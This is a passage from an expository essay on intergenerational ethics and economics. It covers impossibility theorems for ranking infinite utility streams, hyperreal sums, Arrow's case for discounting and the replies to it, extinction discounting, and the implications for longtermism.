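These theorems leave open whether strong Pareto and finite anonymity are compatible with a complete ordering that is neither continuous nor expressible by a social welfare function. Svensson proved that they are in *Equity Among Generations* (1980). He started with a partial ranking that puts x above y if some reordering of finitely many generations in x leaves nobody worse off than in y and somebody better off. This ranks few pairs, and does not, for instance, rank (1, 0, 0, ...) against (0.6, 0.6, 0, ...). To complete the ranking, Svensson applied Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 lemma that any consistent partial ranking can be extended to a complete one.

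The lemma relies on the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each, even if we have no rule for choosing them. The proof therefore shows that there are suitable ways to settle the undecided pairs, but it does not describe any of them.

Zame (2007) showed in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that this is unavoidable. In one version of the argument, let A and B be streams of zeros and ones, with a fair coin toss for each generation, and suppose the ranking is regular enough for "A is better than B" to have a probability.

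1. Reordering finitely many generations never changes the verdict. By a standard theorem, the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, the probability must therefore be 0 or 1.
2. By symmetry, "B is better than A" has the same probability. Both cannot be 1, so both are 0, and A and B are equally good with probability 1.
3. Reverse the first toss in B. The altered stream is just as random as before, so with probability 1 it is also as good as A, and therefore as good as the original B.
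4. But strong Pareto never ranks B and its altered version equally, since they differ for exactly one generation.

So the event has no probability, and the ranking is non-measurable. Dependent choice, a weaker principle than the axiom of choice, is enough for nearly all of economics. If we replace the axiom of choice with it, we cannot prove from the usual axioms of set theory that non-measurable sets exist, so we cannot prove that such a ranking exists either. Zame also showed that even with the full axiom of choice, no explicitly defined ranking can be proved to meet the conditions.

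He also claimed that no ranking with finite anonymity can strictly rank almost all pairs of streams. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, refute this with a small change to Svensson's construction. Their ordering cannot be described explicitly, but it satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and two random streams tie with probability zero. The mistake does not affect Zame's other theorems.

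Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. His version needs only two levels of well-being and a Pareto condition that counts a gain only if infinitely many generations share it. Suppose a new interval starts at each date in an endless list, such as 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on. One stream gives 1 to the generations in periods 1–2, 6–9 and every other interval after that. A second stream gives 1 to those in periods 3–5, 10–14 and so on. Everyone else gets 0. If the second stream is ranked higher, deleting the date 1 from the list reverses the ranking, because the streams swap, except that the generations in periods 1–2 now get 0. Other deletions reverse the result in the remaining cases, so every endless list contains an endless sublist with the opposite result. A collection of lists with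 this property is called a non-Ramsey set, and proving that one exists also takes more than dependent choice.

Lauwers borrows an image from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who likened a non-constructive proof to news that a treasure exists, without its location. In this case, we also know that nobody can construct the ordering. Svensson's theorem shows that the conditions are consistent, but a planner cannot use an ordering without being able to find out how it ranks the options. In practice, the planner must give up one of completeness, finite anonymity or Pareto.

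### Hyperreal sums

Ord gives a partly explicit example. He adds up well-being with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small numbers as well as the real ones. The value of a stream is the hyperreal number that its running totals represent. The running totals of (1, 1, 1, ...) are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and they represent an infinite number called ω. Those of (2, 2, 2, ...) are twice as high, so its value is 2ω. Those of (0, 1, 1, ...) are always one lower than those of (1, 1, 1, ...), so its value is ω − 1. A loss to one generation therefore lowers a stream's value even when the total is infinite.

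Basu and Mitra's theorem does not apply because these values are not real numbers. Diamond's theorem still applies, so the ranking cannot be continuous. It jumps in the same cases as the overtaking criterion.

To compare two streams, we check whether one running total is higher on a "large" set of dates. Any set that leaves out only finitely many dates is large. However we divide the dates in two, such as into odd and even, exactly one part must count as large. Any set that contains a large set must also be large, as must the overlap of two large sets. A collection of large sets that meets these conditions is called a free ultrafilter. Proving that one exists requires a form of the axiom of choice, and nobody can specify one completely.

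The choice can affect how streams are ranked. For instance, the overtaking criterion leaves (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) unranked, but here the first is better by exactly 1 if the odd dates are large, and the two are equally good if the even dates are large. The stream (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) has running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, ..., so its value is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd dates are large and −ω/2 if the even dates are. The same future is therefore infinitely good or infinitely bad depending on the choice, and there is no moral reason to favor odd dates over even ones.

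Ord prefers to assert only what is true for every free ultrafilter. One stream is then better than another exactly when the overtaking criterion ranks it higher, so some pairs of streams again can't be ranked. He also suggests averaging over all the ultrafilters. If half of them contain the set of odd dates, the value of (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) becomes 1/4, which several older methods of summing divergent series also give. But he has no satisfactory definition of this average.

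Delays cause a different difficulty. Putting a neutral period in front of (1, 2, 3, ...) gives (0, 1, 2, ...) and lowers the hyperreal sum by ω. This looks like impatience, because the same levels of well-being merely arrive one period later. But each generation also has one unit less than before, so even weak Pareto ranks the delayed stream lower. No ranking can therefore treat this delay as harmless and still satisfy weak Pareto. For a stream that shrinks toward zero, such as (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...), a delay lowers the hyperreal sum by only an infinitely small amount.

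### Why anonymity cannot cover every reordering

The principle that any reordering, even an infinite one, leaves a stream equally good conflicts with weak Pareto as well as strong Pareto. Lauwers reports an example by Fleurbaey and Michel in which each odd generation t has well-being 1/t and each even generation t has 2 − 1/t:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3/2 | 1/3 | 7/4 | 1/5 | 11/6 |
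| Reordered | 3/2 | 7/4 | 1 | 11/6 | 1/3 | 15/8 |

Each even generation takes the level of the next even one, generation 1 takes the level of generation 2, and each later odd generation takes the level of the odd one before it. The reordered stream uses every original level exactly once, yet every generation is better off. This could not happen with finitely many generations, because reordering would leave the total unchanged.

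Unlimited reordering also has implausible results where no Pareto condition applies. Suppose 99 out of every 100 generations have well-being 1 in one stream, but only one out of every 100 does in another, and all the others have 0. Both streams contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so a reordering turns one into the other, and the principle ranks them equally.

Treating generations equally under some infinite reorderings is compatible with strong Pareto. For example, we can divide the generations into blocks of equal length and reorder within each block, which makes (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). But this form of equal treatment is inconsistent with strong Pareto and stationarity together. In *Ordering infinite utility streams*, Lauwers (2009) looked for the largest families of reorderings that Pareto allows. These families depend on free ultrafilters too, so nobody can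 fully specify how far equal treatment could extend.

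## Arrow's argument for discounting and the replies to it

Arrow thought that universalizability supports treating generations equally, yet he concluded that ρ must be positive. In his lecture, given in 1995 and published in 1999, he offered two arguments for this, both credited to Koopmans. One, which commentators call the strong argument, is that Koopmans' mathematics was "a crushing answer" to the case for equal treatment. The other, which Arrow himself called the weak argument, is that equal treatment would require people to save far too much.

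Arrow's strong argument is that a ranking of endless streams that is continuous and satisfies strong Pareto must display impatience. This is closer to Diamond's theorem than to Koopmans', because it does not assume stationarity. Diamond's theorem puts few limits on how generations are weighted. Weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.15, 0.075 and so on, halving from then on, give a continuous ranking that satisfies strong Pareto but favors the second generation over the first. Weights like these must eventually shrink, because they have a finite sum, but the theorem does not determine when the decline starts or how fast it is.

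### A sacrifice with endless returns

Arrow imagines a world in which all goods perish at once, so nobody can save. He then supposes that the first generation alone can invest, and that each unit it gives up yields a small amount α to each of the infinitely many later generations. Without pure time preference, the total gain to later generations outweighs the first generation's finite loss of well-being from each unit. So however much the first generation gives up, short of everything, it should give up more.

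Suppose each generation has 100 units, α is 0.01, and well-being is the natural logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If the first generation cuts its consumption from 100 to 10, it loses 2.3 units of well-being. Each later generation gains about 0.009, so the gains make up for the loss after about 257 generations. If the first generation cuts further, from 10 to 1, it loses another 2.3 units, and the additional gains take about 2,600 generations to make up for that.

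This duty is very demanding, but it is not contradictory. The overtaking criterion consistently ranks larger sacrifices above smaller ones, as long as something is left to consume. No sacrifice is best in this case, because logarithmic utility makes zero consumption infinitely bad. If zero consumption were only finitely bad, the best plan would be to give up everything.

The demand for a large sacrifice does not depend on an endless future either. If exactly 1,000 generations follow the first, the first generation should give up about 90 of its 100 units, and if 10,000 follow, about 99. Discounting does not reliably remove this demand. If each generation has 1% less weight than the one before, the best sacrifice is zero when α is 0.01, but 89 units when α is 0.1.

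Partha Dasgupta's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), describes an example due to David Gale in which a planner who does not discount has no best plan. Infinitely many generations share a cake that neither spoils nor grows. Extra cake does less good the more someone already has, so evening out any unequal division improves it. But an equal division leaves everyone with nothing, which is the worst outcome. Discounting produces a best plan, but not a fair one. With logarithmic well-being and β = 0.9, each generation eats a tenth of what is left, and the fiftieth gets about 1/175 as much as the first.

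### How much should each generation save?

A critic might object that if investment is possible today, it should also be possible later. Arrow replies that a sound ranking should handle any physically possible set of options. His weak argument does not rely on this reply, because it uses a model from Ramsey's 1928 paper in which every generation can invest and capital earns a constant return α, regardless of how much capital there is.

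On the best plan, shifting a little consumption between neighboring dates brings no gain. The return on capital must therefore equal the rate at which extra consumption loses value, so α = ρ + θg, and consumption grows at the rate g = (α − ρ)/θ. Capital has to grow at the same rate. If it grew more slowly it would run out, and if it grew faster people would be saving more than their consumption ever required. Saving a share s of income makes capital grow at the rate sα, so

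s = (α − ρ)/(θα).

If ρ is zero, s is 1/θ, whatever the return. Arrow cites estimates that put θ at 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two-thirds of income. He calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation and tentatively proposes a ρ of about 1% instead. With θ at 1.5 and consumption growing at 1.2% a year, the discount rate on goods is then just under 3%.

But a ρ of 1% does not solve the problem. Assuming a return of 5%, Dasgupta applies the formula to the values that William Cline, William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern chose in their work on climate economics. The table adds the result for Arrow's values.

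| Values chosen by | θ | ρ | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 1.5 | 0 | 67% |
| Arrow | 1.5 | 1% | 53% |
| Nordhaus | 1 | 3% | 40% |
| Stern | 1 | 0.1% | 98% |

Anyone who finds a saving rate of 67% unacceptable would probably also object to 53%. With θ at 1.5, lowering the rate to 20% would require a ρ of 3.5%, and well-being a century from now would then count only about 3% as much as well-being now.

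The high saving rates depend heavily on the model's assumptions that there is no technological progress and that returns never fall as capital accumulates. In a standard growth model with diminishing returns, in which capital earns a third of income, the saving rate under the undiscounted plan eventually settles at one-third. Technological progress lowers the rate further if θ is above 1, because later people will be richer anyway. A higher θ also reduces saving, and in Ramsey's model a θ of 3 brings the rate down to a third. But θ affects comparisons within a generation too. If one person consumes half as much as another, an extra unit of consumption does eight times as much good for the poorer person when θ is 3, compared with 2.8 times when θ is 1.5.

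Many growth models also have a best plan when future utility is not discounted. The usual condition is that the discount rate on goods, r, exceeds the combined growth rates of population and consumption per head. If ρ is zero, θ is 1.5 and consumption per head grows by 2% a year, then r is 3%, so the condition holds if population grows by less than 1% a year.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2017) replies differently in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, by comparing distance in time with distance in space. Nobody proposes to give distant foreigners less weight for every mile, although helping all of them would also require huge sacrifices. An American donor should prevent two cases of malaria in Ethiopia rather than one in Belize, even though Belize is closer. Similarly, there may be a limit to how much people must sacrifice for the future, but within that limit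 they should do as much good as they can, whenever the benefits come. This answers the weak argument without a positive ρ.

Tarsney also doubts that discounting can stop a planner from postponing consumption forever. In his example, someone in Hell holds a pass to Heaven whose value doubles every day it goes unused. Waiting another day always looks better, so the person never leaves. Discounting the future by 51% a day would persuade the person to use the pass, but not if its value tripled each day instead. Such a high rate would also make it attractive to trade an eternity of mild contentment for one day in Heaven followed by an eternity in Hell.

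### Koopmans' own view

Koopmans did not share Arrow's conclusion. Arrow quotes a 1965 paper in which Koopmans said he held "an ethical preference for neutrality as between the welfare of different generations". Koopmans also argued in that paper that the problem was too unfamiliar for anyone to choose a principle in advance. He preferred to run "logical experiments", applying several principles to a simple model of growth and choosing among them after seeing the results.

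Koopmans' model has a steadily growing population, and the planner adds up well-being per head over time. He found that a best path exists when ρ is zero, but not when it is negative. Equal treatment is therefore possible in this model, a result he called a "close escape for virtue".

Without discounting, a best path exists only because each period counts once, however many people live in it. Suppose population grows by 1% a year. Giving every person equal weight would then give each period 1% more weight than the last, which amounts to a discount rate ρ of −1%. No best path exists in that case, because it is always better to wait a little longer before enjoying the benefits of an early sacrifice. But if periods have equal weight, a person living a century from now counts only about 37% as much as a person living today. Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits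 on the autonomy of ethical thought".

A participant in the discussion of Koopmans' paper called this inference fallacious. If time also has no beginning, then a positive ρ is impossible too in an economy that does not grow, because the weights increase without limit towards the past. By the same reasoning, ρ would have to be zero, and people would have no choice about how to value the future. The participant accepted the mathematics but denied that it could determine what people may prefer.

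### Weighting people by the chance that they will exist

Extinction discounting can give every person equal weight and still produce finite totals. It starts from an idea of the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, who asked what an impartial person would choose given an equal chance of becoming anyone. Such a lottery is impossible with infinitely many people, because the chances must add up to 1. They would add up to more than 1 if each were the same positive number, and to zero if each were zero.

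Defenders of extinction discounting use a lottery over generations that equalizes the chances of people who come to exist. Suppose there is a 10% risk of extinction after each generation, and all generations are the same size. The expected number of generations is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, so the lottery gives a 10% chance of landing in the first generation, 9% in the second and 8.1% in the third. Dividing each figure by the probability that the generation exists gives 10% every time. Maximizing expected well-being in this lottery means weighting each generation by its probability of existing.

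The approach needs three assumptions:

- **Bounded well-being.** If well-being doubled with each generation in the example, each term of the sum would be 1.8 times the previous one, and the total would be infinite.
- **Outside hazards.** The risk comes from events that people cannot influence, such as supervolcanoes or bursts of gamma rays.
- **A finite expected population.** This fails if population grows by 1% a year forever and the yearly extinction risk is only 0.1%.

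The impossibility theorems still hold, and extinction discounting violates finite anonymity because it gives less weight to a benefit moved to a later generation, which is less likely to exist. Its defenders can reply that equality is owed to people who exist and does not require ignoring the chance that a generation will never exist.

In practice, extinction discounting gives the distant future far more weight than pure time preference does. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, well-being 1,000 years from now has a weight of about 0.37. If ρ is 1%, the weight is about 1/21,000. Stern's rate of 0.1% is extinction discounting because, as Tarsney notes, he uses it to represent the risk of a global catastrophe.

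Uncertainty about the risk makes the weights fall more slowly. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% a year, humanity has about an 18% chance of surviving 1,000 years. A known risk of 0.55%, the average of the two, would give only a 0.4% chance. The longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the risk was low. Ord points out that the effective discount rate therefore declines towards the lowest plausible risk.

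If that lowest value is zero, the expected future can become infinite again, as in Ord's example of an unknown yearly risk between 0 and 1%. Extinction discounting then needs the further assumption that the risk will always stay above some positive level.

### What a positive ρ would do to longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that future people matter as much as present people, that there could be vastly more of them, and that actions today can affect whether they exist or how well they live. A positive ρ contradicts the first premise, whereas a risk of extinction lowers the number of future people we should expect without making them matter less. If people can reduce that risk, they also have a reason to do so.

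Suppose each year of human survival is worth one unit, and the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%. The expected value of the future is about 1,000 units, and permanently halving the risk would raise it to about 2,000. If we also apply a ρ of 1%, halving the risk raises the value only from about 91 units to 95. Treating extinction risk as a fixed discount rate would leave out the gain from reducing it altogether. Tarsney observes that few risks are beyond human control. Technology may allow people to deflect an asteroid, and the risks they cannot influence, such as nearby supernovae, are so small that they justify only a negligible rate.

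Longtermists and other critics reject a positive ρ mainly because of what it implies about particular people. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Caring about the Distant Future*, calculates that at 5% a year, one death 200 years from now counts as much as 131.5 deaths 300 years from now. He quotes an example from his 1992 chapter with the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone who has just turned 21 learns that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Cowen adds that a person may be impatient for a steak dinner, but unborn people are not waiting for their lives to begin. He also imagines astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light and return millions of years later, having hardly aged. Pure time preference would make it almost worthless to give them enough fuel to land safely.

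These examples do not answer Koopmans and Diamond, who proved that treating generations equally means giving up other axioms. Cowen replies that well-being is too inexact a concept for exact axioms, and that one future can be better if its running total stays ahead for long enough, such as 200 years with no sign of the lead ending. He adds that a universe with infinitely many inhabitants can produce infinite values whatever the discount rate. Tarsney is sympathetic to rankings that leave some pairs of streams unranked, and doubts that policy should depend on puzzles about an infinite number of generations, which he considers unlikely. Ord's result about uncertain risks makes those puzzles harder to dismiss, but he too thinks it premature to adopt pure time preference just to avoid infinities.

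Longtermists can make many of the comparisons that matter to them without a complete ordering. Suppose one policy gives every generation a well-being of 5, and another gives three generations 6 before extinction, which counts as 0. The first policy's total is lower after three generations, at 15 to 18, but higher from the fourth on, so the overtaking criterion ranks survival higher. Real policies only change probabilities, however, and Ord notes that comparing uncertain prospects takes more than this criterion. Longtermists still need a theory for those comparisons, and the impossibility results make one difficult to find.

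### Duties to nearer generations

Arrow makes the best case for discounting at the end of his lecture. He argues that people have obligations to themselves as well as to others, and need not sacrifice themselves completely to an impartial ideal. This argument does not claim that later people matter less. It draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who defends agent-relative ethics, in which what someone ought to do can depend on who they are. A generation may then give its own well-being more weight than that of its successors, while treating all later generations alike. In a survey that Arrow cites, people gave benefits in 100 years only slightly more weight than benefits in 200 years.

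No generation controls what its successors will save, so each must anticipate their choices. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak analyzed this game in 1968, and Arrow points out that its result can look as if a single planner were discounting at a constant rate. For example, generations might last 30 years, earn a return of 5%, have a θ of 1.5, and give every later generation half the weight they give themselves. If they all save the same share of their wealth, the economy follows the path that a planner would choose with a ρ of about 0.9% a year, which is close to Arrow's own figure.

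This may predict how generations will behave, but it does not justify the discount rate. Each generation in the game would like its successors to save more than they do, and none of them believes that people in 200 years matter less than people in 100 years. Tarsney argues that special duties support at most a flat discount, the same for everyone the duties do not cover. He borrows a case from Parfit in which we can prevent either a small catastrophe in 100 years or a much greater one in 200. Special duties give no reason to favor preventing the earlier one, but a ρ of 1% does unless the later one is at least 2.7 times as bad.

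Family ties might support weights that keep falling for a while. Suppose parents give their children's overall well-being 80% of the weight they give their own, and that well-being includes the children's concern for their own children. Then grandchildren count 64% and great-grandchildren 51%. But these weights apply to a person's own descendants and have no bearing on how a government should compare strangers in 200 years with strangers in 300.

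In a defense of discounting that Tarsney discusses, the philosopher Joseph Heath appeals instead to a division of labor. Countries look after their own citizens partly because they know them best and can help them most cheaply, and each generation might likewise take responsibility for itself and the next one or two. Tarsney replies that cost-benefit analysis already includes the cost and uncertainty of helping distant people, so a discount rate would count them twice. A division of labor is also a better reason for withholding aid than for causing harm. A country may leave famine relief to others, but it may not cause a famine abroad, and Tarsney thinks damage from climate change is like causing the famine.

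A flat discount would still weaken the case for longtermism, though much less than a positive ρ. If people alive today gave everyone born later a tenth of the weight they give themselves, permanently halving a 0.1% extinction risk would be worth roughly 100 units instead of 1,000. With a ρ of 1% instead of the flat discount, it would be worth about 4.
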